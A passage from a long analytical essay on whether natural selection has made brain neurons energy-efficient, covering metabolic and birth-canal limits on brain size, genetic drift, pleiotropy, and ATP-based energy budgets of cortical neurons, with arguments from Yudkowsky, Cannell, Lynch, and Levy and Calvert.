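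Taking in more energy requires time to eat. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out how many neurons a primate could support on raw food. From 11 non-human species they estimated that the energy a primate takes in per hour of feeding rises with roughly the square root of its body mass. Its body's needs rise faster, with mass to the power 0.75. The brain needs 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. An animal just breaks even when

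25.4 × H × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

where H is the hours it feeds each day, M its body mass in kilograms and N its neurons in billions. The left side is the energy it eats and the right side is the energy its body and brain use.

A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, at a body weight of 24 kilograms. A heavier primate can support fewer. Gorillas weigh about 125 kilograms and have an estimated 33 billion neurons. They already feed for almost eight hours on an average day and up to ten in hard conditions. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons for its brain to reach 2 per cent of its body weight, as a human's does, and over two more hours of feeding a day to support them. On the same diet, *Homo erectus* would have needed to feed for more than eight hours a day, and modern humans for more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel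 think that cooking removed the limit, because cooked food is easier to chew and yields more energy.

Cornélio and colleagues dispute both the model and the role of cooking. They point out that the formula for food intake comes from primates that eat mostly plants, so it ignores the meat and fat that early humans could have eaten. In their version, a gorilla that shrank from 110 to 100 kilograms could support about 60 billion neurons, but only if it still ate as much. Under the original formula, its intake would fall by about 5 per cent, or some 180 kilocalories a day, which is enough to support 30 billion neurons. Whether there is a trade-off between body size and number of neurons therefore depends mainly on how food intake scales with body size, and 11 species may be too few to settle that.

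Their case against cooking is stronger. They found no clear link between fire and human activity before about 790,000 years ago, long after brains had begun to expand. They also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days, and the mice got no more energy from the cooked beef than from the raw. But energy still limits brain size. Their model assumes that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories, and it makes brain size depend heavily on how much food an animal can gather in an hour.

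### Risk at birth

A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who called this problem the obstetrical dilemma, argued that walking upright favoured a compact pelvis just as human brains were getting larger, and that the evolutionary compromise was for babies to be born early in their brain development. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, which defends a version of this idea, reports that newborn humans have at most 30 per cent of their adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 per cent in the great apes.

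Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) argue in *Metabolic hypothesis of human altriciality* that the mother's energy supply sets the length of pregnancy and that the pelvis has little to do with it. According to the University of Rhode Island, where Dunsworth worked, they calculated that even one more month of pregnancy would take a mother beyond what her metabolism can sustain. Other critics question whether wide hips are a disadvantage. Undark's *Of Evolution, Culture, and the Obstetrical Dilemma* reports that women walk and run as efficiently as men.

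The energy explanation has problems of its own. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy, which makes it harder to see why an energy ceiling would trigger birth. There is also evidence that the pelvis constrained birth early in human evolution. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* simulated births in australopithecines, upright-walking human relatives with ape-sized brains, and concluded that mothers could not, on average, have delivered infants with brains as developed as a newborn ape's.

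Other primates also have a tight fit. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborns' heads with mothers' pelvises in 29 primate species. Humans had the tightest fit among apes, but several monkeys and bushbabies had a tighter one. By the study's measure, a newborn squirrel monkey's head is nearly twice the size of the bony opening. It can pass through because the mother's pelvic ligaments loosen, temporarily doubling the opening's area. In one captive colony, 16 per cent of squirrel monkey infants were stillborn. Macaques also have a fairly tight fit, but researchers who monitored 281 Japanese macaques over 27 years could link no deaths of mothers or infants to birth.

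The pelvis and the mother's energy supply probably both limit brain size at birth, and the marginal argument does not depend on which matters more. A larger brain at birth increases the risk to mother and infant, the energy the mother has to supply, or both. Growing the brain after birth instead only postpones the energy demand, since a five-year-old's brain still uses about 44 per cent of the child's resting energy. None of these limits comes from how well neurons compute, so a fetus with better neurons would still have to fit through the same pelvis.

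### Does a tight budget make neurons efficient?

The energy that brains use explains why animals aren't more intelligent. It also means that selection favours neurons that use little energy, just as a haulage company that owns few lorries because fuel is expensive benefits from lorries that use little fuel. So we can't conclude that neurons are probably poor computing elements just because selection favours reproduction rather than intelligence.

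The model shows how strongly selection favours more efficient neurons. Suppose a mutation reduces the fitness lost per neuron by a fraction e, without changing what the neurons do. The total loss falls from cn to cn(1 − e), so fitness rises by cne. At the optimum cn equals a, so in the invented example a 1 per cent reduction raises fitness by 1 unit. The optimal number of neurons also rises to a/(c(1 − e)), so selection would then favour more neurons and the animal would become cleverer.

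If a mutation let every neuron do the work of 1 + e neurons, the benefit would rise by a ln(1 + e), which is roughly ae when e is small. So in this model, selection favours a neuron that does 1 per cent more work about as much as one that uses 1 per cent less energy. How much intelligence evolves depends on how much it benefits the animal, but selection favours producing it efficiently at any brain size.

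The benefit of a more efficient brain is also largest in species whose brains use the largest share of the body's energy. Cutting the brain's energy use by 1 per cent cuts a human's resting energy use by about 0.2 per cent, but most other mammals' by only 0.03 or 0.04 per cent. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* suggests that the human brain's high energy use favoured dendrites with energy-saving shapes. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* describes neural systems as evolving under constant pressure to balance computing capacity against limited energy and space. Two separate questions are whether the right mutations arise and whether savings this small can spread despite the effects of chance.

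This objection succeeds against anyone who infers that neurons are wasteful because brains are small or use little power. It also makes it reasonable for Levy and Calvert to start from the premise that evolution tends to produce energy-efficient outcomes. But selection favours efficiency at the tasks that affected ancestors' reproduction, with each resource weighted by how much its use reduced that reproduction.

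The tasks matter because the benefit in the model includes only abilities that helped an animal leave descendants. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. A correlation cannot show that slowness itself helped them, but if it did, selection would have made their brains worse at the test. Similarly, a circuit that judges very efficiently whether fruit is ripe might be hopeless at multiplying two large numbers.

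The term c combines energy with growth time and risk. If energy makes up half of c, a mutation that cuts energy use by 1 per cent lowers c by only half as much as one that cuts every component by 1 per cent, and it can lower fitness if it also delays growth. The components also change with the environment. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's formula implies that a 70-kilogram primate on raw food takes in about 237 kilocalories an hour, so it would have to feed for more than two hours a day to support 86 billion neurons. A person with a supermarket nearby can get the same energy in minutes. Neurons that used twice the energy to work somewhat faster might benefit that person, but they could have starved an ancestor who had to forage for the extra food.

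## Why natural selection can miss its own optimum

Even after hundreds of millions of years of favouring neurons that use less energy, natural selection may not produce neurons that use as little as living cells could. It acts only on the mutations that happen to arise, and it acts weakly when the differences between animals are small.

### Every step has to work

Natural selection usually can't reach a better design if the intermediate animals would do worse, because a lineage has to keep living and breeding while its design changes, unlike a machine that an engineer can take apart and rebuild. For example, there is no obvious series of useful steps from an axon to a metal wire, because an incomplete wire carries no signals.

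Even a useful mutation is usually lost the first time it appears. It starts in one animal, which may die young or happen not to pass it on. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the standard approximation that a mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large, therefore disappears about 94 times out of 100.

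A mutation is less likely to spread when its benefit depends on another mutation. Suppose mutation B gives an animal 5 per cent more offspring, but only if the animal also carries mutation A. When one animal in a hundred carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once every animal carries A, B's chance rises to about 10 per cent. Complex adaptations therefore tend to evolve one part at a time, and each part has to be useful before the next one exists.

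*Evolution of biological cooperation* treats adaptation as a search problem and analyzes how the time it needs grows with the number of genes. Evolution can finish the search if the time grows as a power of that number, such as its square, but not if it grows exponentially. With 100 genes, the square is 10,000, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, far more generations than life has had.

### Genes with several effects

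Most genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. A mutation that makes a sodium channel close sooner might save energy in one type of neuron but disrupt the timing of another that uses the same channel.

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a simple way to picture the problem. Treat an animal as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits, and its optimum as another point at distance d. A mutation moves the animal a distance r in a random direction. When n is large, the chance that the move brings it closer to the optimum is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

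r√n / 2d

If a mutation's size is a fifth of the distance to the optimum, its chance of helping is 31 per cent when an organism has 25 traits, 16 per cent when it has 100 and 2 per cent when it has 400. Smaller mutations are more likely to help, but each one helps less.

*The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) points out that complexity looks like too much of a disadvantage to evolve in this model. Evolution seems able to partly avoid this problem, since the simulated neural networks in the study evolved restricted pleiotropy, in which a mutation affects only some of the traits. Brains probably benefit from restricted pleiotropy too, but nobody has measured how many traits a typical mutation in a neuron's genes affects.

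### Inherited layouts

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the voice box, runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round a large artery near the heart and climbs back up the neck. In our fish-like ancestors this route was short. As necks grew longer, the nerve still formed on the same side of the artery in the embryo, so it stretched. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long, which requires extra nerve fibre and delays signals, with no known benefit. A mutation that rerouted the nerve would have to change an early stage of embryonic development, on which much else depends.

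Complexity can also build up without ever being useful. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*. Suppose one protein happens to stick to another and stabilizes it. The stabilized protein can then pick up mutations that would have ruined it on its own. Once it does, the cell needs both proteins to do what one used to do. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list many features of cells that may have arisen this way, though undiscovered useful functions could explain some of them.

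### Changing conditions

A beneficial mutation that does spread takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's selective advantage. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 2,760 generations, or 69,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, fewer than 500 generations. Many human traits are therefore likely to suit conditions that no longer exist.

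Selection also stops maintaining what an animal doesn't currently need. Our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because their diet supplied plenty of it, and sailors whose diets lacked it later died of scurvy.

### The drift barrier

Genetic drift is random change in how common genes are from one generation to the next. Biologists express its strength through the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as much as the real one. Ne is usually far smaller than the number of animals alive. Kim gives rough values of at least 100 million for bacteria, 100,000 to a million for invertebrates, and 10,000 to 100,000 for vertebrates.

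An advantage well below about 1/(2Ne) makes almost no difference to which version of a gene prevails. When Ne is 10,000, that threshold is 0.00005, or one extra descendant in 20,000. Some biologists use 1/Ne instead, as does *GTDrift*, a database of genetic drift in different species. The factor of two hardly matters, because the effect of selection weakens gradually as the advantage shrinks.

Kim gives a formula that shows how it fades. Suppose a gene has a better version and a worse one. In the long run, the odds of finding the better version throughout the population are

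m × e^(2Ne·s)

where s is its advantage and m is the rate of mutation from worse to better divided by the rate from better to worse. Mutations damage a well-adjusted gene more often than they improve it, so in this invented example m is 0.1. The table gives the resulting chance of finding the better version.

| Advantage (s) | Ne = 10,000 | Ne = 100,000 | Ne = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 10% | 21% | over 99.9% |
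| 0.00005 | 21% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0005 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With no advantage, the chance would be 9 per cent. An advantage of 0.000005 therefore barely raises the chance of success in the smallest population, but makes success almost certain in the largest.

*Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) concludes that the average member of a species will rarely be at the optimum, for two reasons. Mutation often pushes a trait away from the optimum faster than selection can restore it. And as a trait improves, each further improvement usually adds less fitness, until the trait reaches the drift barrier, where the gain is too small for selection to outweigh chance. In one of Lynch's calculations, the average value of a trait is five times higher when the effective population size is a million than when it is a thousand, even though selection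 is identical.

Proteins behave much as this theory predicts. One or two mutations are usually enough to stop a protein folding properly, so the margin of stability looks dangerously thin. Lynch cites many laboratory experiments that made proteins more stable with little or no loss of function, which is evidence against biologists' older explanation that more stable proteins would work less well. Greater stability seems to be possible, but its benefit seems too small for selection to maintain it.

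Even a small saving in the brain's energy use may be large enough for selection to favour. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) treats the fitness a cell loses on a trait as proportional to the trait's share of the cell's energy budget. If the same holds for a whole animal, a mutation that cut the human brain's energy use by 1 per cent, and so the body's by 0.2 per cent, would bring a fitness advantage of 0.002, which is 40 times the threshold for selection to act at an Ne of 10,000. This probably exaggerates the advantage, because an animal with plenty of food may lose nothing by using a little more energy.

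Drift can therefore explain many small wastes of energy, but not a single large one that one mutation could remove without doing harm elsewhere. A mutation that saved 0.01 per cent of the brain's energy, perhaps by trimming one protein in one type of neuron, would bring an advantage of only 0.00002. A thousand of these savings would cut the brain's energy use by about a tenth, yet selection would hardly favour any of them.

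### Large animals with small populations

Large animals tend to have small populations, so they should carry more of these small inefficiencies. According to *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, Ne scales roughly as body mass to the power −0.2. An animal a thousand times heavier than another would therefore have about a quarter of the other's Ne, which would make its drift barrier about four times as high.

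Some comparisons fit the idea that selection is less effective in smaller populations. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a 2024 review, reports that stretches of DNA that control genes stay much the same among rodents but decay quickly in primates, which have smaller effective populations. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* reports that ciliates grow nearly ten times as fast as several other groups of single-celled organisms of the same size. The few available estimates put the effective populations of ciliates at about ten times those of the other groups, or more.

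Other comparisons don't fit the prediction that useless DNA should accumulate in species with small populations. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* found that the link between population size and genome size disappeared once the analysis accounted for common ancestry.

Kim applies the idea to neurons. Most vertebrate neurons pass their input through the cell body and send out one signal, whereas some invertebrate neurons compute separately in different branches. In the worm *C. elegans*, two segments of one neuron track upward and downward bends of the head independently. Kim suggests that drift may help explain why vertebrates lack such economical cells. This is weak evidence, because the two groups differ in many other ways, but the general warning about drift is sound. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* points out that studies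 comparing species of different sizes nearly always explain the trends by trade-offs or physical limits, although differences in Ne alone could produce them. The same problem applies to comparisons of neurons between species such as mice and whales.

### How accurately cells copy DNA

The drift barrier has been tested most thoroughly in DNA copying. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favors more accurate copying. Lynch argues that once errors are rare, reducing them further brings too little benefit for selection to overcome drift. As this predicts, species with larger Ne have lower mutation rates across all of life, over a thousandfold range.

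The picture is less clear within animals. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) found that almost all animals have between one and ten mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, whether they breed within weeks or after decades. One possible reason is that two effects roughly cancel in long-lived animals. Their small populations weaken selection, but a fault that adds mutations every year does them more harm before they breed, which strengthens selection against it.

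Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, argue that the barrier is the wrong explanation. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations and repeatedly cut each line down to a single cell, so that selection could hardly act and random mutations built up. If selection had already made DNA copying as accurate as it could, these mutations should nearly always have made copying less accurate. Of the 44 lines they could compare, 19 copied their DNA less accurately than the original yeast, but 13 copied it more accurately, and 10 of those had at least halved their mutation rate. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, also nearly halved the mutation rate.

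Liu and Zhang also estimated the barrier for humans at 0.15 mutations per generation in the part of the genome that matters, while the observed number is 2.9. Yeast's mutation rate is more than 3,000 times its barrier. They conclude that selection holds the mutation rate at an intermediate level, either because more careful copying takes time and energy or because some mutations are useful. Their estimates of the barrier depend on several uncertain quantities, but the yeast lines with better copying are hard to dismiss.

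*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes bacteria that had lost one of their DNA repair systems and soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means. Cells check their DNA in several layers, and selection acts on the total number of errors, so a better check at one layer weakens selection on the others. Similarly, if a brain circuit averages the signals of many synapses, selection for reliable individual synapses may be weaker.

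### How close other systems come to their limits

ATP synthase, the protein machine that makes most of a cell's ATP, is the usual example of biology at its best. Protons flow through it and turn a rotor, which drives the chemical reaction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says it may be close to 100 per cent efficient, though he cites no measurement.

Cannell has argued on the web forum LessWrong that such successes are the rule. His examples include the copying of DNA, which he says takes about one ATP molecule per bit. A critic replied that one ATP still releases almost 30 times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can produce. Cannell answered that this limit applies only to computing that is infinitely slow or hopelessly unreliable, so the practical limit is higher. This is a fair point about energy, but the yeast experiments show that DNA copying could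 be more accurate.

He also mentions that eyes can detect single photons. A photon is the smallest possible amount of light, so no receptor can respond to less. But even an eye this sensitive can miss many of the photons that reach it, or register some that never arrived.

Ordinary enzymes are less efficient. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even and colleagues, 2011), as reported by Lynch, compared enzymes from different parts of a cell's chemistry. Those in secondary metabolism, away from the main energy supply, were on average about 30 times less efficient than those in central metabolism. Some reactions may be harder to speed up, but the pattern is what one would expect if selection refines an enzyme only as far as the organism benefits. Bacterial enzymes were also slightly better than those of organisms with a smaller effective population size (Ne).

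Plants store at most 4 or 5 per cent of the energy in sunlight, even though photosynthesis is old and nearly all life depends on it. Another of Cannell's critics compared them with a solar cell that captures 39 per cent of that energy, connected to equipment that stores 95 per cent of the cell's output by splitting water. Together they would store about 37 per cent. Cannell objected that the figure for plants covers everything a plant does with its energy. By his figures, a plant cell can turn up to 28 per cent of the sunlight into ATP and a similar molecule, and about 9 per cent remains once the cell has made sugar.

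Both calculations can be right, because they stop at different points. Unlike a solar cell, a plant has to make and repair itself. But some of the loss looks avoidable. In full sun, leaves may have to discard up to 80 per cent of the light energy they absorb, because the later chemical steps can't use it fast enough and the surplus would damage the cell.

Attempts to improve photosynthesis also suggest that it falls short of the optimum. A biotechnology company has made poplars grow faster by adding genes from pumpkins and green algae. These improvements had apparently not evolved in the poplar's own lineage. The ordinary poplar may still be well suited to a forest, where faster growth might bring weaker wood or less resistance to drought. But the result suggests that related organisms can be stuck at different local optima, and that by moving genes between them, people can make changes that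 selection within one species can't.

### The inverted retina

The light receptors in the vertebrate eye are at the back of the retina, so light has to pass through several layers of neurons and their connections to reach them. The nerve fibres have to leave through a hole in the retina, which produces a blind spot. Kim regards this layout as plainly inefficient. The main eyes of spiders also have a lens, but their receptors face the light and they have no blind spot, so living tissue can build the other arrangement. Kim speculates that genetic drift contributed to the vertebrate layout.

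Cannell thinks the inverted retina is at least as good as the alternative. An inverted retina uses space inside the eyeball for neurons that compress the image before sending it to the brain, so the optic nerve can be thin. An octopus has its receptors in front but needs a large mass of fibres to carry the raw signals to a lobe behind the eye. Birds of prey have inverted retinas and the sharpest sight of any animal. The physics of light usually limits vertebrate vision more than the retina does.

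His critics answered that a large eye has plenty of room, so vertebrates could have evolved those neurons behind the receptors and kept the compression. Both sides argued over modelling by Kröger and Biehlmaier, which partly supports each of them. They found that the inverted layout saves a lot of space in small eyes and a worthwhile amount even in fairly large ones, but that scattered light may make it the worse layout in species with large eyes.

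All vertebrates inherited this layout from a common ancestor, so their thousands of species count as a single case. The fact that none has reversed it is consistent with both views. If the layout is a mistake, it is a small one, because hundreds of millions of years of adjustments have made it work extremely well. A design can be stuck at a local optimum and still perform almost as well as the best possible one.

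### The argument from age

Yudkowsky uses ATP synthase to argue that brains are unlikely to be well optimised. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism has to pass through it, so strong selection has had a long time to perfect it. Neurons are younger, and he puts their energy use far above the physical minimum. General intelligence is younger still, so its design should be the least refined of the three.

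Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same molecules. He holds that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, and that anyone who believes they have found a flaw in an evolved design is probably mistaken. He thinks that if cells copy DNA using close to the minimum energy, we should expect neurons to be efficient too.

A LessWrong commenter replied that this record may be biased, since a paper that finds a trait optimal may be easier to publish than one that finds it mediocre. Cannell thought the mediocre result would be easier to publish, because a badly designed process under strong selection would be surprising, and he mentioned papers on an apparently inefficient photosynthetic enzyme. Another commenter accepted a narrower version of his claim, that particular cell functions are near a local optimum, given how strongly selection acted on them in the ancestral environment.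 This version also accounts for scurvy. Pareto optimality also becomes easier to satisfy with each added measure, because a design that is worst on nine measures is still Pareto-optimal if it is best on the tenth.

Yudkowsky gives too much weight to a trait's age. If improvement stops at the drift barrier, or when a trade-off makes it pointless, a trait that reaches that limit in ten million years won't be any better after a billion. Photosynthesis and DNA copying are ancient and indispensable, yet people have found ways to improve them. The evidence from enzymes better supports the other half of his argument, that selection refines bottlenecks most.

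### From molecules to neurons, and from neurons to thought

The success of ATP synthase only partly carries over to neurons. Neurons benefit from its efficiency because they run on the ATP it makes, but they can still waste that ATP. ATP synthase also has an unusually simple job, turning one form of energy into another, so any energy it loses is lost output. A neuron's output is a signal, so using more energy can be worthwhile if the signal arrives sooner or more reliably.

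Population size also differs. ATP synthase evolved in microbes, and with an effective population size of 100 million, selection can favour fitness advantages as small as 0.000000005. In a vertebrate with an effective population size of 10,000, the threshold is ten thousand times higher. But the basic parts of neurons go back to early invertebrates, which probably had larger populations, and the brain uses so much energy that it is something of a bottleneck too.

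Kim proposes that selection acts most strongly on traits that directly affect how an animal interacts with the world, and leaves the mechanisms beneath them freer to drift. The example is a small network that drives the rhythmic movements of a lobster's gut. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of it with different electrical properties, and about a fifth produced a suitable rhythm. If many settings work equally well, selection for the rhythm won't pick out the best one. But two networks with the same rhythm may use different amounts of energy, and selection can act on that difference if it is large enough.

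On this view, efficiency should be most common in neurons that deal directly with the outside world. Most of the evidence for efficient neural codes comes from the senses and the control of natural movements, as Kim notes. Efficient coding in the eye is therefore poor evidence that the parts of the brain used for abstract reasoning are equally efficient.

Those parts are about two and a half million years old, which is about 100,000 human generations. If each improvement brought a 1 per cent advantage and had to wait for the previous one to spread through a population of a million, there would have been time for only about 36. More are possible, because improvements that don't depend on each other can spread together, but the estimate suggests that a long chain of refinements to something recent is unlikely to be complete. Cannell replies that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain,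 and that its basic architecture is about 100 million years old. If human reasoning mostly uses old circuits in larger numbers, selection has had plenty of time to refine them, at least for the tasks that earlier mammals faced.

Yudkowsky says that the brain's software is less than 1 per cent as efficient as the theoretical maximum, which goes much further than the argument from age allows. Recent evolution is a reason to expect some inefficiency, but it doesn't show whether the shortfall is a factor of two or a thousand.

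## What neurons spend energy on, and how economical they are

Measuring how much energy neurons use can narrow down how inefficient they are, which we can't determine by arguing from natural selection. Neuroscientists calculate how many ATP molecules each process in a neuron should need, and separately measure how much glucose and oxygen living brain tissue uses. If the two totals disagree badly, at least one of the assumptions behind them is wrong.

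### Adding up the ATP

In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the energy audit that most later ones start from. They studied rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains cell bodies, dendrites and synapses. For most processes, they estimated how many sodium ions enter the cell each time, divided by three to get the number of ATP molecules needed to pump them out, and multiplied by how often the process happens. They assumed that each neuron fires an average of four spikes a second. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, spikes at that rate used 47 per cent of the energy, the currents that transmitter sets off in receiving cells used 34 per cent, maintaining resting voltages used 13 per cent, and recycling transmitter and moving calcium used the other 6 per cent.

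Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the method to humans. Human cortical neurons have dendrites and local axons about two and a half times as long as those of rodents, and Lennie estimated that each neuron makes 17,500 synapses. On these figures, one spike and everything it sets off use 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Currents in the receiving cells account for just over half of that, and sending the spike along the axon accounts for a third.

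Lennie then worked out how many spikes the cortex has the energy for. Brain scans show that the human cortex uses enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Drugs that block the sodium–potassium pump cut the tissue's energy use by about half, so the pumps use 1.7 × 10²¹. Maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their support cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that. The remaining 0.4 × 10²¹, shared among 19 billion neurons, is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes a second, or one spike every six seconds. If a neuron has to fire 50 times a second to send a strong signal, only one in 312 can do so at any moment. Even when Lennie chose values that all reduced the energy needed per spike or increased the energy available, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes a second.

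Both audits overestimated the energy used by the spike itself. Attwell and Laughlin had based their figure on the squid's giant axon, and mammalian neurons turned out to let in much less sodium. Howarth and colleagues revised the budget in *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012). *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* gives an older figure of 384 million ATP for one spike, leaving out its effects on other cells. The revised figure is 119 million, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests a second error, which is that the early calculations assumed too low a chance that a spike makes a synapse release transmitter. Correcting either mistake moves the largest share of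 the budget from spikes to synapses. A related budget by Harris and colleagues, which *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* describes, shows the change:

| Budget | What the percentages are of | Spikes | Currents in receiving cells | Resting voltages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | signalling in rodent grey matter | 47% | 34% | 13% |
| Lennie | all energy use in human cortex | 6% | 7% | 38% |
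| Harris and colleagues | signalling in rodent grey matter | 22% | 50% | 20% |

Lennie's percentages look so different mainly because he includes the cell's upkeep and assumes that neurons hardly ever fire. The energy used by spikes and synapses rises with the firing rate, while the energy needed to maintain resting voltages does not.

The later budgets still disagree. One version puts spikes at 9 per cent of the total for grey matter, while *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a recent review, attributes 80 per cent of the brain's energy use to synapses. Estimates for upkeep are even less certain. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured the fall in oxygen use. Rebuilding the cell's two main kinds of internal scaffolding accounted for 25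 and 22 per cent of oxygen use, and making fats for 18 per cent. Other budgets allow 11 per cent for all upkeep of this kind.

These disagreements matter when judging which part of a neuron is wasteful. But even a perfectly accurate breakdown would show only where the energy goes, and a process that uses half the energy may still be using as little as its function requires.

### What mental effort adds

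Thinking hard uses little more energy than resting. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow, and estimated that energy use rises by about 5 per cent during effortful, goal-directed tasks. *The restless brain* also reports that the increase is often below 5 per cent, and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with noticing over half a century ago how little tasks change the brain's total energy use.

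Energy use can change much more in one region than in the brain as a whole. Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex used about 50 per cent more glucose when people watched a flickering pattern than when they were in darkness or had their eyes closed. The whole-brain change is small partly because most of the brain is not involved in any one task, and some regions become less active as others become more active.

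The 5 per cent is only the energy a task adds to what the brain uses at rest, so it doesn't mean that thinking takes almost no energy. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that tasks also depend on background activity, because neurons that were much quieter at rest would save energy but respond slowly when a task began. The resting brain also regulates the body and consolidates memories. Nobody knows whether these benefits justify the other 95 per cent, so the 5 per cent figure isn't evidence that the brain's energy use is either optimal or wasteful.

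The brain seems less economical in how it obtains the extra energy. Cells normally burn glucose completely with oxygen, which yields 30 to 32 ATP molecules per glucose molecule. During tasks, the brain makes more use of the first stage alone, which yields two. Theriault (2023) calls this surprising given how much biologists emphasise energy efficiency. The brain may do this because the first stage can speed up faster than the rest. If so, it uses more glucose to get ATP sooner, and a measure based only on glucose would leave out this benefit.

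### Computing and communicating

Levy and Calvert, who regard the neuron as optimal, separated the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication. They define computation as turning a neuron's inputs into an output, and communication as carrying information from place to place without changing it, as the optic nerve does. Their idea of what a neuron computes comes from an earlier paper, *Neural computation from first principles* (Levy, Berger and Sungkar, 2016), which treats a neuron as a device that estimates one hidden quantity from its inputs, such as how strongly a certain feature is present in an image. The time between one spike and the next represents the estimate, and a shorter gap means a larger value.

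Levy and Calvert's audit starts with 17 watts of glucose. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) reports that the brain leaves about 11 per cent of this unoxidised and loses 8.89 watts as heat, so only 6.19 watts reach its cells as ATP. The grey matter of the cortex gets 3.09 watts and the white matter 1.85. Levy and Calvert assign about 0.1 watts to cortical computation and 3.5 watts to communication, 35 times as much. *Brain power* adds that 27 per cent of the cortex's power goes on growing synapses and related work, which it interprets as the energy needed to be able to learn.

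The ratio of 35 depends on disputed estimates. In this audit, computation means pumping out the ions that excitatory currents carry into the receiving cell, while communication includes spikes, maintaining the resting voltage of axons and recycling transmitter. But in Harris and colleagues' budget, currents in receiving cells use about half the signalling energy. If their share is anywhere near that in the human cortex, either computation uses far more than 0.1 watts or most of those currents must count as communication.

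Even 0.1 watts is far above the physical minimum. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, it comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per neuron per second. If each neuron fires once a second and each spike conveys 6 bits, each bit takes about 9 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 300 million times the Landauer limit at body temperature. Levy and Calvert's own factor is roughly similar, at 10⁸.

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, explain why this number is so large. A neuron's membrane stores charge, which the cell loses each time it fires and resets. They calculate that charging a typical membrane from −66 to −50 millivolts takes 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At 6 bits per spike, that is about 17 million times the limit, and allowing for leaks and inhibitory inputs raises the figure roughly a hundredfold. It is so high mainly because the cell moves an enormous number of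 ions to convey a few bits.

They try to defend optimality by redefining computation more narrowly. On their account, 99.998 per cent of the energy goes on communication inside the neuron, from the synapses to the sodium channels that start the spike. They count only the adding up of opened channels as computation, and its last step, just before the spike, might come close to the limit. They also note that if about 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes around 3 microvolts on average, about the size of the random voltage fluctuations that heat causes.

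This is an interesting hypothesis about one molecular step, but even if it's true, the neuron uses no less energy, because the signals still have to get from the synapses to the channels, whatever we call that process. The match with thermal noise may not mean much, since Karbowski (2024), in *Information thermodynamics*, points out that heat isn't the most important source of noise in a whole neuron.

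### Predicting the number of synapses

Levy and Calvert make a more testable claim about how many inputs a neuron should have. More inputs give a better estimate, but with diminishing returns. If the inputs are roughly independent, the information grows as half the logarithm of N, the number of synaptic transmissions the neuron receives before it fires, while the energy needed to handle them grows in proportion to N. A simplified version of the calculation is

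bits per joule = ½ log₂ N / (F + cN)

where c is the energy each transmission uses and F is the fixed energy needed to send out a result, however many inputs went into it.

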